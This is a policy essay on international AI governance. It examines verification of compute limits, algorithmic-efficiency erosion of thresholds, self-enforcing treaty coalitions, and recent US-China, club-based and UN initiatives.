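Safety research is a better candidate for cost sharing, because companies may underfund it. But a state can fund a small amount of safety research on its own, which it can't do with a particle accelerator. The United Kingdom pays for its own AI Security Institute, so some of this work is already worth the cost to one country. Pooling money matters most for experiments that need large amounts of compute. Governments can share even these costs without a treaty. In July 2025, the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose partners include its Canadian counterpart, Amazon and Anthropic.

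Llewellyn Smith expects the core of an international AI organisation to be its staff, supported by computing power, which would take much less time to acquire than a reactor. He suggests attaching the organisation to an existing body, which would provide administrative support from the start. Members could pay in cash, as at CERN, and the organisation could buy compute by open tender. Using a single supplier would make the equipment more compatible, but governments would then argue about whose industry received the money.

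A joint safety project may face bigger obstacles than funding. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that such a project could struggle to get enough access to models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can influence models directly. A laboratory with plenty of chips but no access to the newest models would be studying the problems of older ones. Governments that host developers could require them by law to provide access, which would probably help more than a larger budget.

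Sharing the cost of independent evaluation saves money by avoiding duplication, even if the pooling condition doesn't hold. Suppose a thorough test of a model costs 2, and ten governments each value the result at 3. Each would pay for its own test, so together they would spend 20, although one test could inform all of them for 0.2 each. A network of AI safety institutes, formed by nine countries and the European Union in 2024, has already run joint testing exercises. Developers could pay for the tests instead, as aircraft makers pay fees to European regulators, but an evaluator that depends on a company's money may hesitate to fail its products. Some duplication is still useful, since a second team can find what the first one missed, and China is unlikely to rely on a test that only American officials have run.

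The case is stronger still for verification technology, such as devices that could show what a data centre's chips are doing without revealing trade secrets. Companies have little reason to develop it, because hardly anyone will buy it until governments have an agreement to verify. The development costs are probably small compared with CERN's, and a large state could afford them. Joint work would mainly help with trust, since a government that helped design a device has less reason to suspect that it contains a hidden way to spy. For this reason, the United Kingdom and Norway worked together from 2007 on equipment to check the dismantling of nuclear warheads without revealing their design.

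### Compute and expertise for poorer states

Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Poorer governments may see little point in rules for a technology they cannot use or supervise, so it will be hard to persuade them to join a regime that offers them only rules.

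Donors have different reasons to fund different kinds of "capacity." Computing power for a university in Nairobi would mostly benefit Kenyans. That may be a good reason to provide it, but it would be development aid, which donors will compare with spending on clinics and schools. Training a team to repair government networks after an AI-assisted attack also protects other countries, because intruders can use compromised machines to attack targets elsewhere. Donors have a selfish reason to pay for that team, as rich countries had when they helped poor ones eliminate smallpox.

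In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund that would help countries obtain compute, data and expertise. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes something similar, a public-private partnership modelled partly on Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries. According to the paper, the partnership could not distribute some useful models widely because they might also help people cause harm, and many societies lack the education and infrastructure to benefit from the others. Access over the internet would be cheaper than building data centres and would let the provider watch for misuse, but it would leave the recipient dependent on the country where the servers are.

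The Multilateral Fund is a poor guide to the size of such payments. A refrigerator factory can document the cost of new equipment, but most developing countries have no frontier AI developer whose conversion costs could be measured. A government that promised never to host an unsafe developer might be giving up nothing, and paying for that promise could encourage other governments to threaten to host one. The fund's method would work better for duties with measurable costs, such as securing a data centre or running an incident-reporting office. It would still not address the largest sources of risk, the United States and China, which can afford safeguards but hesitate for other reasons.

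### A "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different institutions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called in 2017 for an international laboratory that would do AI research in the public interest. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared a planned €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres to CERN. Her aim was to make Europe more competitive. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory and a moratorium on building the most advanced models anywhere else.

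For a laboratory that competes with companies, cost is the first problem. The think tank CFG estimated in 2024 that a European version would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. Averaged per year, that is about 2% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. CERN can use an accelerator for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the laboratory's members would have to agree on large purchases repeatedly. Major projects at CERN need unanimous approval, and a laboratory that took as long as ITER to start work would be useless for frontier AI.

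Critics also object that a joint laboratory would speed up the development of more capable models. The race model partly supports this objection. With maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a sixth team to five raises the probability of disaster from 80% to 83%, whereas merging the five into two lowers it to 50%. A joint laboratory therefore reduces risk in the model only if it replaces competitors. Restricting the laboratory to safety research would only partly address the objection, because some safety techniques also make models more useful. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into popular products.

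MAGIC avoids that objection because it would replace its competitors, but it would concentrate power in a single institution. It would depend on a worldwide moratorium that somebody would have to verify and enforce, and that the companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI would have to accept. CERN offers little guidance on sharing control of something so valuable. Its convention forbids military work and requires openness, which suits particle physics but not a model that could help someone build a weapon. If MAGIC kept its models secret, states outside it would have to trust its members, and every member would have to trust the country hosting the data centre.

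## Whether compliance can be checked

MAGIC's moratorium would achieve little unless states could tell whether anyone was still building advanced models elsewhere. Even a modest promise, such as testing every model before release, does not reassure a rival that cannot check it. Verification means gathering evidence that lets states judge whether others are keeping an agreement.

The more a state gains by cheating, the better the evidence must be. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state gains 1 by racing instead of being careful, so a penalty of more than 1 deters it if detection is certain. If others detect racing with probability *q*, the penalty must exceed 1/*q*. At a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 4, which is the most a state can win by racing.

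An activity is easiest to verify when it depends on an object that inspectors can count, few suppliers or sites handle that object, others can detect a violation early enough to respond, and inspection does not expose secrets. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium because it meets these conditions fairly well. A recent promise about military AI does not meet them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, according to the US government, both presidents believe humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Neither side has explained how this would work. Whether an officer can overrule a system depends on its software and on habits inside a command centre, and no military would let a rival inspect either.

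### Why proposals focus on compute

Most of what goes into an AI model is hard to count. The weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and an engineer can carry an algorithm in their head. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at the American think tank RAND and elsewhere, compares the resources a regime might track. Electricity is hard to track because it has many other uses, and data and algorithms are hard to track because they take up very little physical space. Compute is easier because frontier development needs thousands of specialised chips for months, and few other activities do.

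The chips also come from a small number of companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and Google designs its own with Broadcom. TSMC manufactures most of them with ASML's machines, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory they need. Server makers assemble the chips into racks and sell these mainly to cloud and AI companies. Outsiders can estimate some of this flow. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s. China has a partly separate supply chain, in which SMIC manufactures chips for Huawei, so an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover that too.

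Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes use. Supplying that takes a power station or a large grid connection, and satellites can usually see the construction. But inspectors cannot tell from power use alone whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

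### Detecting a violation in time

How much time inspectors have depends on the limit they are enforcing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, propose a very strict limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They consider a long halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of losing control of AI that far surpasses people. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would apply well below today's frontier.

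At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The agreement would allow at most 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but 100,000 would take seven hours. Monthly visits to a large data centre would therefore come too late, and Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first. They concede that other countries would still have little time to react if a state openly broke the agreement. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but it would also end the existing AI services that the proposal is meant to preserve.

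### Checking without exposing secrets

A developer's weights and algorithms are worth stealing, and a government may fear that inspectors will pass them to a rival. Inspections may also reveal how capable a competitor is, and in the race model that knowledge increases the risk.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some chips, might reduce both dangers. The developer and the inspector each supply encrypted information to a program that both have already examined. The chip runs the program without showing either party the other's information, then signs the result. If the result is only "pass" or "fail", the inspector learns very little else. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute used such features for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit. But they expect current versions to be hackable, and a state protecting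 its most valuable technology would probably want much stronger assurance.

### The layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose that organisations declare their large collections of chips and how they use them. Inspectors would check that the declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large data centres remain undeclared. A violator will look for the weakest check, so if three catch 90% of violations and the fourth catches 30%, the regime catches about 30%.

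**Chip accounting** follows chips from the factory to their owners. Export enforcement already requires some of this work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates both video inspection of data centres and checks that a customer's declared use fits its business as relatively established. Audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to each customer would be new. A US rule issued in November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Congress is also considering a requirement, approved by a House committee, to track the location of exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

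Experience with these measures could help in building an international register, but China would be unlikely to accept American export records as proof of American compliance. The register would also have to be extremely accurate. If it missed 1 per cent of Broadcom's shipments in that quarter, it would omit the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 operations in a day and a half. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding chips that companies have already bought, as well as monitoring new ones.

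**Site inspection** checks the register against what is in the building. Inspectors can count chips, look for signs of tampering, install cameras and examine a building's design during construction. Satellite images help them decide where to look. Baker and colleagues treat images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because neither is reliable enough alone against a state determined to hide something.

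**Workload monitoring** is meant to establish what the chips are doing. One approach uses secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved basic software. That software could keep a signed log of the chip's activity for confidential analysis. Another approach uses separate devices that record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. This method would produce raw evidence of how the declared chips were used but does not address undeclared ones.

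Inspectors could also rerun part of the training. A developer would save its model at intervals and declare the code and data used in each segment between saves. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of segments on computers that both sides trust. If 5% of the segments were false, rerunning 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors could also use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity, although they could miss small amounts of undeclared work within the margin of error.

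**Personnel and intelligence sources** depend on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. Inspectors could interview staff or give them a protected way to report violations, and national intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the other state's cooperation. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people it would be 26%, so these sources may become less effective as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people are involved.

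### What is ready

Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification, of which one is based on chips' own features, two on separate devices, and three on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 98%. They call the layers "largely independent", but this seems optimistic for whistleblowing and interviews, since both depend on the same employees, whom a state may be able to frighten into silence.

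| Method | What exists | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Sales records, customer checks, video inspections | A register that rivals trust; the location of chips already sold |
| Site inspection | Practices from other industries and treaties | Agreed access; better ways to find undeclared sites |
| Features built into chips | Secure boot and Confidential Computing on some chips | Much stronger security; possibly replacement of older chips |
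| Separate monitoring devices | Basic sensors and analytical methods | Reliable analysis; perhaps millions of devices; tests by skilled attackers |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Established methods | Protection for staff; evidence of how well they work for AI |
| Intelligence | Existing national agencies | Evidence that a government can share without exposing its sources |

States could therefore start checking compliance fairly quickly using people and paperwork, but strong technical verification still needs much more research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, although many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing with authorities and companies.

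The two governments have made less progress than the researchers. In mid-November 2026, their planned mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced systems. Inspectors could use common tests to judge declared models, but would still need another way to find undeclared ones.

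### How a compute limit ages

Even a perfectly enforced compute limit becomes less effective as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a capability takes *C* operations to reach today, and better algorithms and data divide this requirement by *g* every year. After *t* years the requirement is *C*/*g*^*t*. A limit of *C*/10 therefore stops blocking the capability when *g*^*t* reaches 10, after ln 10 / ln *g* years. This is about 2.1 years if *g* is 3 and 1.3 years if *g* is 6. To block the capability for five years, the limit would have to start at 1/243 of today's requirement if *g* is 3 and 1/7,776 if *g* is 6.

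For example, the MIRI limit is a quarter of the compute that DeepSeek used for R1, so with a *g* of 3, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit about 15 months after R1's release.

Estimates of *g* range from about 1.1 to 300 once their error margins are included, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The article gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several narrower estimates, including one of about 3 from *The Price of Progress* (2025). That paper used the prices of open-weight models to measure the compute needed to run a model, rather than to train one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a high estimate, based on comparing the cheapest models to reach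 each level of capability.

| What the estimate covers | *g* | Years that a one-tenth limit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 1.09 | 26 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 2.3 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| Running open-weight models at a fixed test score | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 2.0 (1.2 to 5.3) |
| All training, Epoch AI author's best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.6 to 3.3) |
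| Catching up with an existing capability | 60 | 0.6 |

The lowest estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which retrained old and new kinds of model to compare their efficiency. At a very small scale, the innovations it tested gave a combined gain of about 8 times, whereas an earlier study had estimated 22,000 times over a decade. Much of the difference comes from a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale, above all the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A limit that kept all training small would therefore lose its effect slowly. The MIRI limit is probably too high to benefit much from this, since Epoch AI notes that the projected gain already exceeds 20,000 times at 10^23 operations. But that projection extends five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

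Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a larger one's answers. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps developers catch up with little compute, and this kind of progress matters most for a limit meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. But it would probably slow if a worldwide limit stopped anyone from training stronger models to learn from. Past estimates of *g* may therefore overstate how quickly such a limit would become outdated.

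A limit on spending would become outdated faster than a limit on computing operations, because better algorithms weaken both limits and cheaper chips further weaken the spending limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3. At those rates, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, or tenfold in 1.7 years.

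The formula also assumes that *g* stays constant, but AI could raise it by doing more of the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can keep accelerating without extra chips or researchers only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency and AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not a probability, but the result gives governments a reason to review a limit more often than past trends suggest.

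### The open-weight lag

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a limit on training can no longer keep that model's capabilities from spreading. The time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one therefore roughly measures how long governments have to prepare. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed models, depending on the benchmark. In 2025, using a broader index, it put the average lag at about three months.

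Neither estimate covers the models of 2026. Both also depend on tests that developers can train for, so an open-weight model may be further behind in practical work than its scores suggest. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused. That figure is loosely related to the open-weight lag, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Three months would barely be enough time to repair widely used software, let alone to prepare vaccines.

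### Does compute remain a useful object?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. Baker and colleagues also accept that a rule based on computing operations may not capture what policymakers care about, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

Newer methods have strengthened her objection. Since OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer, which a limit on training does not restrict. One reply is that serving such a model to many people still takes thousands of chips, so inspectors who monitor chips can oversee its use as well as its training. But a few users of a dangerous model might cause serious harm, and their activity could be too small to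 notice. Scher and colleagues call the trend an early sign that the basis of their proposal may be weakening. They believe the proposal would be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but that controls on use would have to be more invasive once a dangerous model existed.

The training runs needed to reach a given capability also keep getting smaller. Baker and colleagues reply that verification could still ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities and use them for defence before they spread, without having to hold back any particular capability for ever. On this view, even a two-year limit is useful.

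Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be possible against every danger. They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient AI, because otherwise inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if feasible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. A serious weakness in the proposal is that a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, would last only if the research restrictions also held, and those are much harder to verify.

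Open-weight models are a separate problem for compute rules, because published files cannot be recalled and altering a model takes far less compute than training one. Supporters of compute rules can answer that the original training run still needs a large data centre. Inspectors could require safety tests at that stage, before the model is published, but this would not affect models that are already public.

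How useful it is to control compute therefore depends on the rule being checked. To show that nobody has trained a forbidden model, states would have to account for nearly every large collection of chips in the world. It is much easier for a developer to show that it tested a particular model before release, because it can cooperate with inspectors and only has to give them evidence about that model.

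## Which states must join and why they would stay

Verification helps only with states that have joined. A treaty binds the governments that accept it, and no authority can make others join or reliably stop members from withdrawing. To last, an agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

### Why a voluntary agreement stays small

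In the ten-country example, each country's precaution costs it 2.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1. Suppose some of the countries agree to take the precaution whenever that leaves them better off as a group. With two members, each would receive 2 at a cost of 2.5, so they would not act. With three, each would receive 3, for a net gain of 0.5, so they would act. If one of the three left, the other two would stop taking the precaution and the leaver would lose its gain of 0.5, so all three stay.

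With four members, each state gets a net benefit of 1.5. But if one leaves, the other three still find the precaution worthwhile, so the state that left gets a benefit of 3 without taking the precaution itself.

| Members | Net gain of each member | What a member would get by leaving | Total for all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 30 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 6 | 52.5 |
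| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 75 |

In any agreement of four or more countries, a member that leaves saves 2.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own precaution, so it gains 1.5. A country outside a three-member agreement gets 3 and would get only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. The stable agreement therefore has three members and yields 22.5 of a possible 75.

Barrett (1994) studied a more general version of this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In his model, identical countries choose how much pollution to cut. Members pick the cuts that are best for them jointly, each outsider picks the cut that is best for itself, and nobody punishes a country for staying out. He found that an agreement can keep many members only when full cooperation would benefit countries little more than no cooperation. He reached a similar conclusion for countries that can respond to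 each other's past behaviour.

If the cost of the precaution rises to 8.5, acting is worthwhile only with at least nine members, so the stable number is nine. They and the one outsider gain 13.5 in total, which is 90% of the possible 15. In the lower-cost example, where there is much more to gain, the agreement captures only 30%. A large number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement will achieve much.

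The model understates governments' reasons to stay, because they also keep agreements to protect their reputations. However, it overstates how well the threat of collapse would deter them from leaving. In the model, three members stay only because each believes that the other two would stop taking the precaution if it left, but a government with strong domestic reasons for a precaution could not make that threat convincingly.

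### Making it costly to stay out

A penalty of at least 1.5 on any country that leaves would cancel the gain from leaving, so all ten could stay. But the members would have to impose the penalty themselves, and their power to do so depends on how many members there are.

Trade restrictions can keep countries in a large agreement and still fail to attract enough members to form one. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, and each restriction makes every outsider lose 0.2. A country that left a ten-member agreement would face nine restrictions and lose 1.8, so it would stay. But a country outside a three-member agreement loses only 0.6, and it would not join until eight others had.

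A minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only once a given number of states have joined, can solve this problem. If the number were nine, no country would pay for precautions until the penalties were strong enough to keep the others in. A clause requiring all ten could work even without penalties, provided each country believed the treaty would fail if it refused. Each would then join for 7.5 rather than get nothing. But if nine joined and one refused, the nine would each gain 6.5 by going ahead anyway, so a country that expected them to do so would refuse and collect 9.

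States sometimes hold to a clause that keeps a treaty from entering into force until certain named states ratify it, which lets a few of them block it for everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. If an AI treaty named both countries, other members would not have to restrain their own developers while the United States and China remained outside the treaty, but either country could prevent it from entering into force.

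In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modeled trade penalties in a world of 15 regions. Members of his club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. Without the tariff, the only stable coalitions did very little to cut emissions. With a small tariff, a large coalition was stable at moderate carbon prices, but participation was much harder to sustain at the highest prices. Nordhaus assumed that governments would change trade law to permit the tariff and that nonmembers would not retaliate.

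Trade penalties would work less well between the leading AI powers. China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for cars and electronics. A government may also gain far more by leaving than it would lose to any tariff. If it believes the first country to develop much stronger AI will dominate the others, a tariff of a few per cent on its exports won't persuade it to stay.

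Members can instead reserve some benefit for themselves, such as the help with civilian nuclear energy promised in the nuclear treaty. In the example, a benefit worth more than 1.5 to each member would make leaving unprofitable. Members of an AI agreement could offer each other advanced chips, access to the strongest models, or computing power for research.

Such a reward gives states less reason to join once outsiders can get a substitute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. He also says that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China builds its own supply. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, so it may still value access to better chips. But a government already spending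 heavily to do without American chips is unlikely to accept burdensome rules to get them.

Software patches and incident warnings would make poor rewards, because members are also safer when outsiders have them.

### Which states an AI agreement needs

A group of ten identical countries represents AI development poorly, because computing power is concentrated in two countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN's scientific panel, which found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

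Suppose two of the ten countries are large and gain 2 from each precaution, while the other eight gain 0.75. The total benefit of each precaution is still 10. If the two large countries agree to take precautions, each gains 4 and gives up 2.5, for a net gain of 1.5. If either leaves, the other stops and both lose that gain. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing without tariffs or rewards, and the other eight countries benefit without taking precautions themselves.

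This example ignores the advantage of racing against a careful rival. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing yields 4 instead of 3, but only until the rival notices and races too, after which both get 1. Suppose the two states receive these payoffs every year for ten years. A state that keeps the agreement gets a total of 30. A state that cheats for *t* years before the other notices gets 4*t* + (10 − *t*), or 10 + 3*t*, which exceeds 30 only if it can cheat for about seven years. With these payoffs, fairly slow verification would be enough. But if a lead of a few months decided the competition permanently, even quick detection might come too late. Much of the disagreement about whether the United States and China could keep an agreement is about which case is closer to the truth.

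Other states become essential for particular rules. A register of chips needs the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies make the chips, the memory or the chipmaking machines. A rule on publishing model weights needs every country with a capable developer. Including Taiwan in a UN treaty would be awkward because China claims the island and the UN does not admit it. A smaller group can be more flexible. Tanner and colleagues report, for example, that Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, through a separate joint statement.

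### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far accepted only light commitments to each other. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call.

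The hotline between the two governments would be most useful if an AI agent from one country entered the other's infrastructure by accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. But a government can only share what it knows, and OpenAI recorded the breach of Australia's Medicare portal about a month before telling Australia. The hotline would therefore also need national rules that require developers to report promptly to their own governments.

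Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI was the understanding about human involvement in military decisions. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow an AI system to choose targets by itself once a general had ordered the operation.

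Neither government appears to have slowed its AI development as part of these talks. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the military understanding would not affect the competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The existing commitments may well last, but mainly because they require little of either side, which makes them poor evidence that a more demanding agreement would last.

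### Clubs of willing states

Norway and Finland started the coalition behind the September declaration on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission who had signed by 21 September. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain and South Africa, and ministers from Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

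The Call also asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed international institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no capability thresholds. Britain, France, Japan and India were not founding signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Call therefore has wide support among states that would benefit from restraint, but none yet from the United States or China, which would have to limit their own AI development the most.

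On 9 November, France led a second declaration, the Paris Call, which tries to get around that problem by including companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive results. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, they also promised early-warning systems for serious incidents.

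This approach reaches two leading American developers without their government's consent. But Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not signatories, and a signatory that delayed a model to test it could lose customers to them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The published versions also differ. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results on "risk management and verification", while the Canadian version leaves out verification.

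Pax Silica offers its members more. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths, and it had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its declaration is also non-binding and concerns supply chains, not model safety.

China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. It could give poorer states access to Chinese models and expertise, which many of their governments want more than safety rules.

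None of these groups is yet a club in Nordhaus's sense, because none makes a valuable benefit depend on following safety rules. Pax Silica has valuable benefits it could withhold but no safety rules, while the Call and the Paris Call promote safety with little to offer in return. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the European Union have joined Pax Silica, and their leaders also signed the Call. They could propose that Pax Silica require companies receiving the most advanced chips to secure their models and report incidents. The United States would have to agree, since Pax Silica depends on American technology and diplomacy.

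### The United Nations

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to give all 193 member states a seat. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports participants from nearly 170 states. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

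EJIL: Talk! found little agreement on principles in the statements governments submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Governments also had little to suggest about where to deal with AI's risks to peace and security. They agreed most on wider access to the technology and the ability to govern it. A universal agreement that starts from this common ground would probably do more to spread AI than to restrain it.

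China supports the UN process more warmly than the United States does. *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025) welcomes both the Dialogue and the UN scientific panel. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, and a Chinese official repeated this position in April 2026 (China Daily, 2026). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. China's willingness is hard to judge, because supporting a forum without powers commits it to almost nothing. Its response to a proposal by UN members to inspect Chinese data centres would make it much clearer.

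The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it cannot impose anything on them that they haven't already accepted. In December 2025 four of its members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. France then used its presidency of the Council to convene a meeting on 23 September 2026, which the Center on International Cooperation calls the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

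### Two states, a club or everyone

| Membership | Effectiveness | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Covers about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers; misses developers elsewhere | Two governments can agree quickly if both want to, but distrust can stop everything | Other states bear some of the risk and have no vote |
| Club | Can reward members and penalise outsiders; weak if the main host states stay out | Weeks for a declaration, longer for an organisation | Better if any state that accepts the rules can join |
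| All UN members | Can include every possible weak link; reluctant members tend to dilute the rules | Two Dialogue sessions in two years | Every state has a voice, though not equal influence |

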